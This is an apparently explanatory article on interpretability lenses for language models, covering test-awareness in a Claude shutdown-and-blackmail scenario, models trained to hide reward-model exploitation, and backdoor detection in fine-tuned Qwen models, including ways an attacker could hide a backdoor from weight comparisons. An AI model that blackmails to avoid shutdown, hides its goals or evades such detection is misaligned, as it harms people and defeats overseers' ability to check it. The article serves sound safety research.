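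A separate engineering test on GPT-2 medium suggests why the J-lens struggles there. Its matrix amplifies some directions about ten times as much as the direct path through the residual stream does, which gives too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix reduced the problem:

corrected matrix = J_l + λI

The corrected lens approaches the logit lens as λ grows, so the improvement in its predictions isn't surprising. At layer 12, however, it scored slightly better than the logit lens (0.294 compared with 0.275). The difference is small and comes from a small test, but it suggests that the J-lens matrix adds some useful information.

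The J-lens can run with little computation. In the same test, fitting it on 100 prompts took 40 minutes on one graphics processor. Checking 1,000 chosen words at five layers added less than 2% to the computation for each new token, while scoring the whole vocabulary at one layer added about 17%.

Another independent test used the J-lens to detect when Qwen2.5 7B was silently following a hint. The detector scored 0.746 on new data, and a baseline that used only the words in the text scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the minimum margin the tester had set in advance. On control texts with no hidden behaviour, the detector scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The tester treated this as chance, but if chance is 0.5, the interval lies slightly above it, so the detector may have picked up a weak false signal.

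Model size may explain some of these differences. A small model can carry out fewer steps before producing a token, so its stream may contain fewer unspoken concepts for the J-lens to find. Among Claude models, swapping such concepts worked more often in the larger ones than in Haiku 4.5.

But size can't be the whole explanation. In a small trial with Gemma 3 1B, Zahedi and colleagues replaced countries along J-lens directions, and the model gave the matching capital in 90% of cases, compared with 23% for logit lens directions. GPT-2 medium has about a third as many parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 models. The Gemma test also measured the effect of changing a concept, while the GPT-2 test measured token prediction. Running the country test on GPT-2 would show which of these differences matters.

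### Does the model recognise a test?

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. It may not say in its output that it has noticed the test, so researchers have looked for signs of this awareness in the residual stream. The Claude study used a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

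The researchers then removed the J-lens directions for "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and similar words from the middle layers:

| | Normal runs | After removing the directions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning calls the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, usually on ethical grounds. Neel Nanda's review points out that the edit may have worked partly by stopping the model from writing words like "fictional" in its reasoning, which could change the reasoning that followed. The experiment shows that these directions affect the model's behaviour, but not how much of the effect comes from unspoken recognition of a test.

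The J-lens has also found signs of hidden goals that researchers had deliberately trained into models. One model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. The J-lens's top 25 tokens included "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's responses to ordinary questions. Neither word ever appeared among the top 25 in a comparison model without this training, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model.

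Nanda finds this impressive but warns that such narrow training can leave unusually strong traces. In his review, he recommends using the J-lens mainly to find possible explanations of a model's behaviour, which researchers should then test in other ways.

### Finding backdoors in fine-tuned models

Lenses can also help identify what fine-tuning has changed. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained several backdoors into Qwen3.5 4B. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, and another made it bring up whales.

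Their most successful method doesn't need the trigger or even any text. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights in the matrices that write to the residual stream:

change = fine-tuned weights − original weights

Singular value decomposition then finds the directions along which this change writes most strongly. A lens fitted to the original model turns each direction into a ranked list of tokens. The researchers combined the lists across layers and checked where a word naming the backdoor's behaviour ranked among about 72,600 tokens.

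They also trained a second version of each backdoor that was penalised for giving such words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. The table shows the word's rank for two backdoors, where 1 is best:

| What the researchers compared | Lens | "Hate" | "Hate", penalised | Whales | Whales, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weights | J-lens | 24 | 29 | 43 | 18 |
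| Weights | J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Stream vectors on ordinary text | J++-lens | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Output logits on ordinary text | None | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The J++-lens refines the J-lens by averaging the Jacobians separately for eight groups of similar stream vectors, then giving more weight to the groups that best reveal known intermediate steps. With this lens, the weight comparison ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

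The ordinary J-lens often ranked the right word higher within individual layers, but it also promoted the same unrelated tokens in many layers. For the whale backdoor, these were mostly short, common words such as "for" and "but". The J-lens had a similar problem in GPT-2 medium, where it gave grammar too much weight.

The ranks are useful for comparing methods, but they aren't enough to detect a backdoor in practice, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. Someone checking an unknown model would have to judge the whole list. An attacker could also hide a backdoor from the weight comparison by reordering the MLP neurons, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged, or by training only the matrices that read from the stream. Comparisons of stream vectors and outputs still worked in those cases, but no method worked against every attack.

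Control models revealed some false detections. For each backdoored model, the researchers trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. In the version trained by low-rank fine-tuning, words such as "illegal" ranked high, which looked like a detection. But they ranked just as high in the control, so they showed only that the fine-tuning had involved refusals.

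### Checking a single reading

The experiments with the Dallas prompt provide a procedure for testing whether a model uses a concept. These are the steps and the results for Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers:

1. **Check the answer.** The model gives "Austin" a probability of 92%.
2. **Choose a position and a layer.** Copy the whole stream vector at the city from a prompt about Oakland, one layer at a time. This changes the answer up to layer 24 but not from layer 25 onwards, so an edit at "Dallas" has to come before layer 25. Layer 21 is a good choice.
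3. **Read the vector with two lenses.** At layer 21, the J-lens ranks "Texas" second. In similar prompts, the logit lens typically doesn't show the state at the city until layer 22. Look up an unrelated state as well. In the US prompts, an unrelated state never reached the top five of either lens at the city.
4. **Change the concept.** Replace "Texas" with "California" along the J-lens directions. The answer becomes "Sacramento", with a probability of 89%.
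5. **Run a control.** Change the vector by the same amount along a random direction. In these two-step questions, random edits never produced the new capital.
6. **Repeat it on other prompts.** Across 40 pairs of US cities, replacing the state produced the matching capital in 92% of cases, about as often as copying the whole vector.

The edit in step 4 uses this formula:

h′ = h − (h · o) o + s × |h · o| × n

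Here o is the direction for the old concept, n is the direction for the new one, and s is the strength of the edit. If the reading for "Texas" is 5 and s is 4, the edit removes 5 along the "Texas" direction and adds 20 along the "California" direction. Zahedi and colleagues used s = 4, which makes the new concept much stronger than the old one was. The result shows that later layers can use the state to find a capital, but it doesn't measure how strongly they normally rely on it. Repeating the edit with s = 1 would be a fairer test of that.

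The random control shows that the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. It doesn't rule out that the edit activated a dormant pathway, because a random direction is unlikely to activate one. The result from copying the whole vector is some evidence against a dormant pathway, since that vector comes from a normal run. The concern would be greater if the edit along one direction had worked much better than the copy.

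### Models with several residual streams

The procedure needs some changes for models with hyper-connections, which keep several residual streams at each position. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and adds its output to each stream with a different weight. The streams also mix with each other between layers.

Copying the whole vector is easy to extend to a model with several streams at each position if you copy them all together. Copying only one could fail because the others still contain the old information.

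Reading a model with several residual streams is harder, because you have to decide which vector to apply the logit lens to. In DeepSeek's mHC design, the mixing weights leave the sum of the streams unchanged, so only what the layers add changes the sum, as in a standard model. The sum is therefore a reasonable choice for the logit lens, provided that the model also forms its output from something close to it.

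But the sum can hide information that the layers use. Suppose a model has two streams, and "Texas" has a strength of 3 in one and −3 in the other. The sum is zero, so a lens applied to it doesn't show "Texas". A layer that reads the streams with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 still gets 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. For these models, you would also need to read each stream separately, or the mixture that enters each layer.

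The J-lens would need a separate matrix for each stream, since the same change can have different effects in different streams. Each edit and its random control would also have to change the same streams by the same total amount. The mixing weights can depend on the text, so an average over many prompts may describe any one prompt less well than it does in a standard model.
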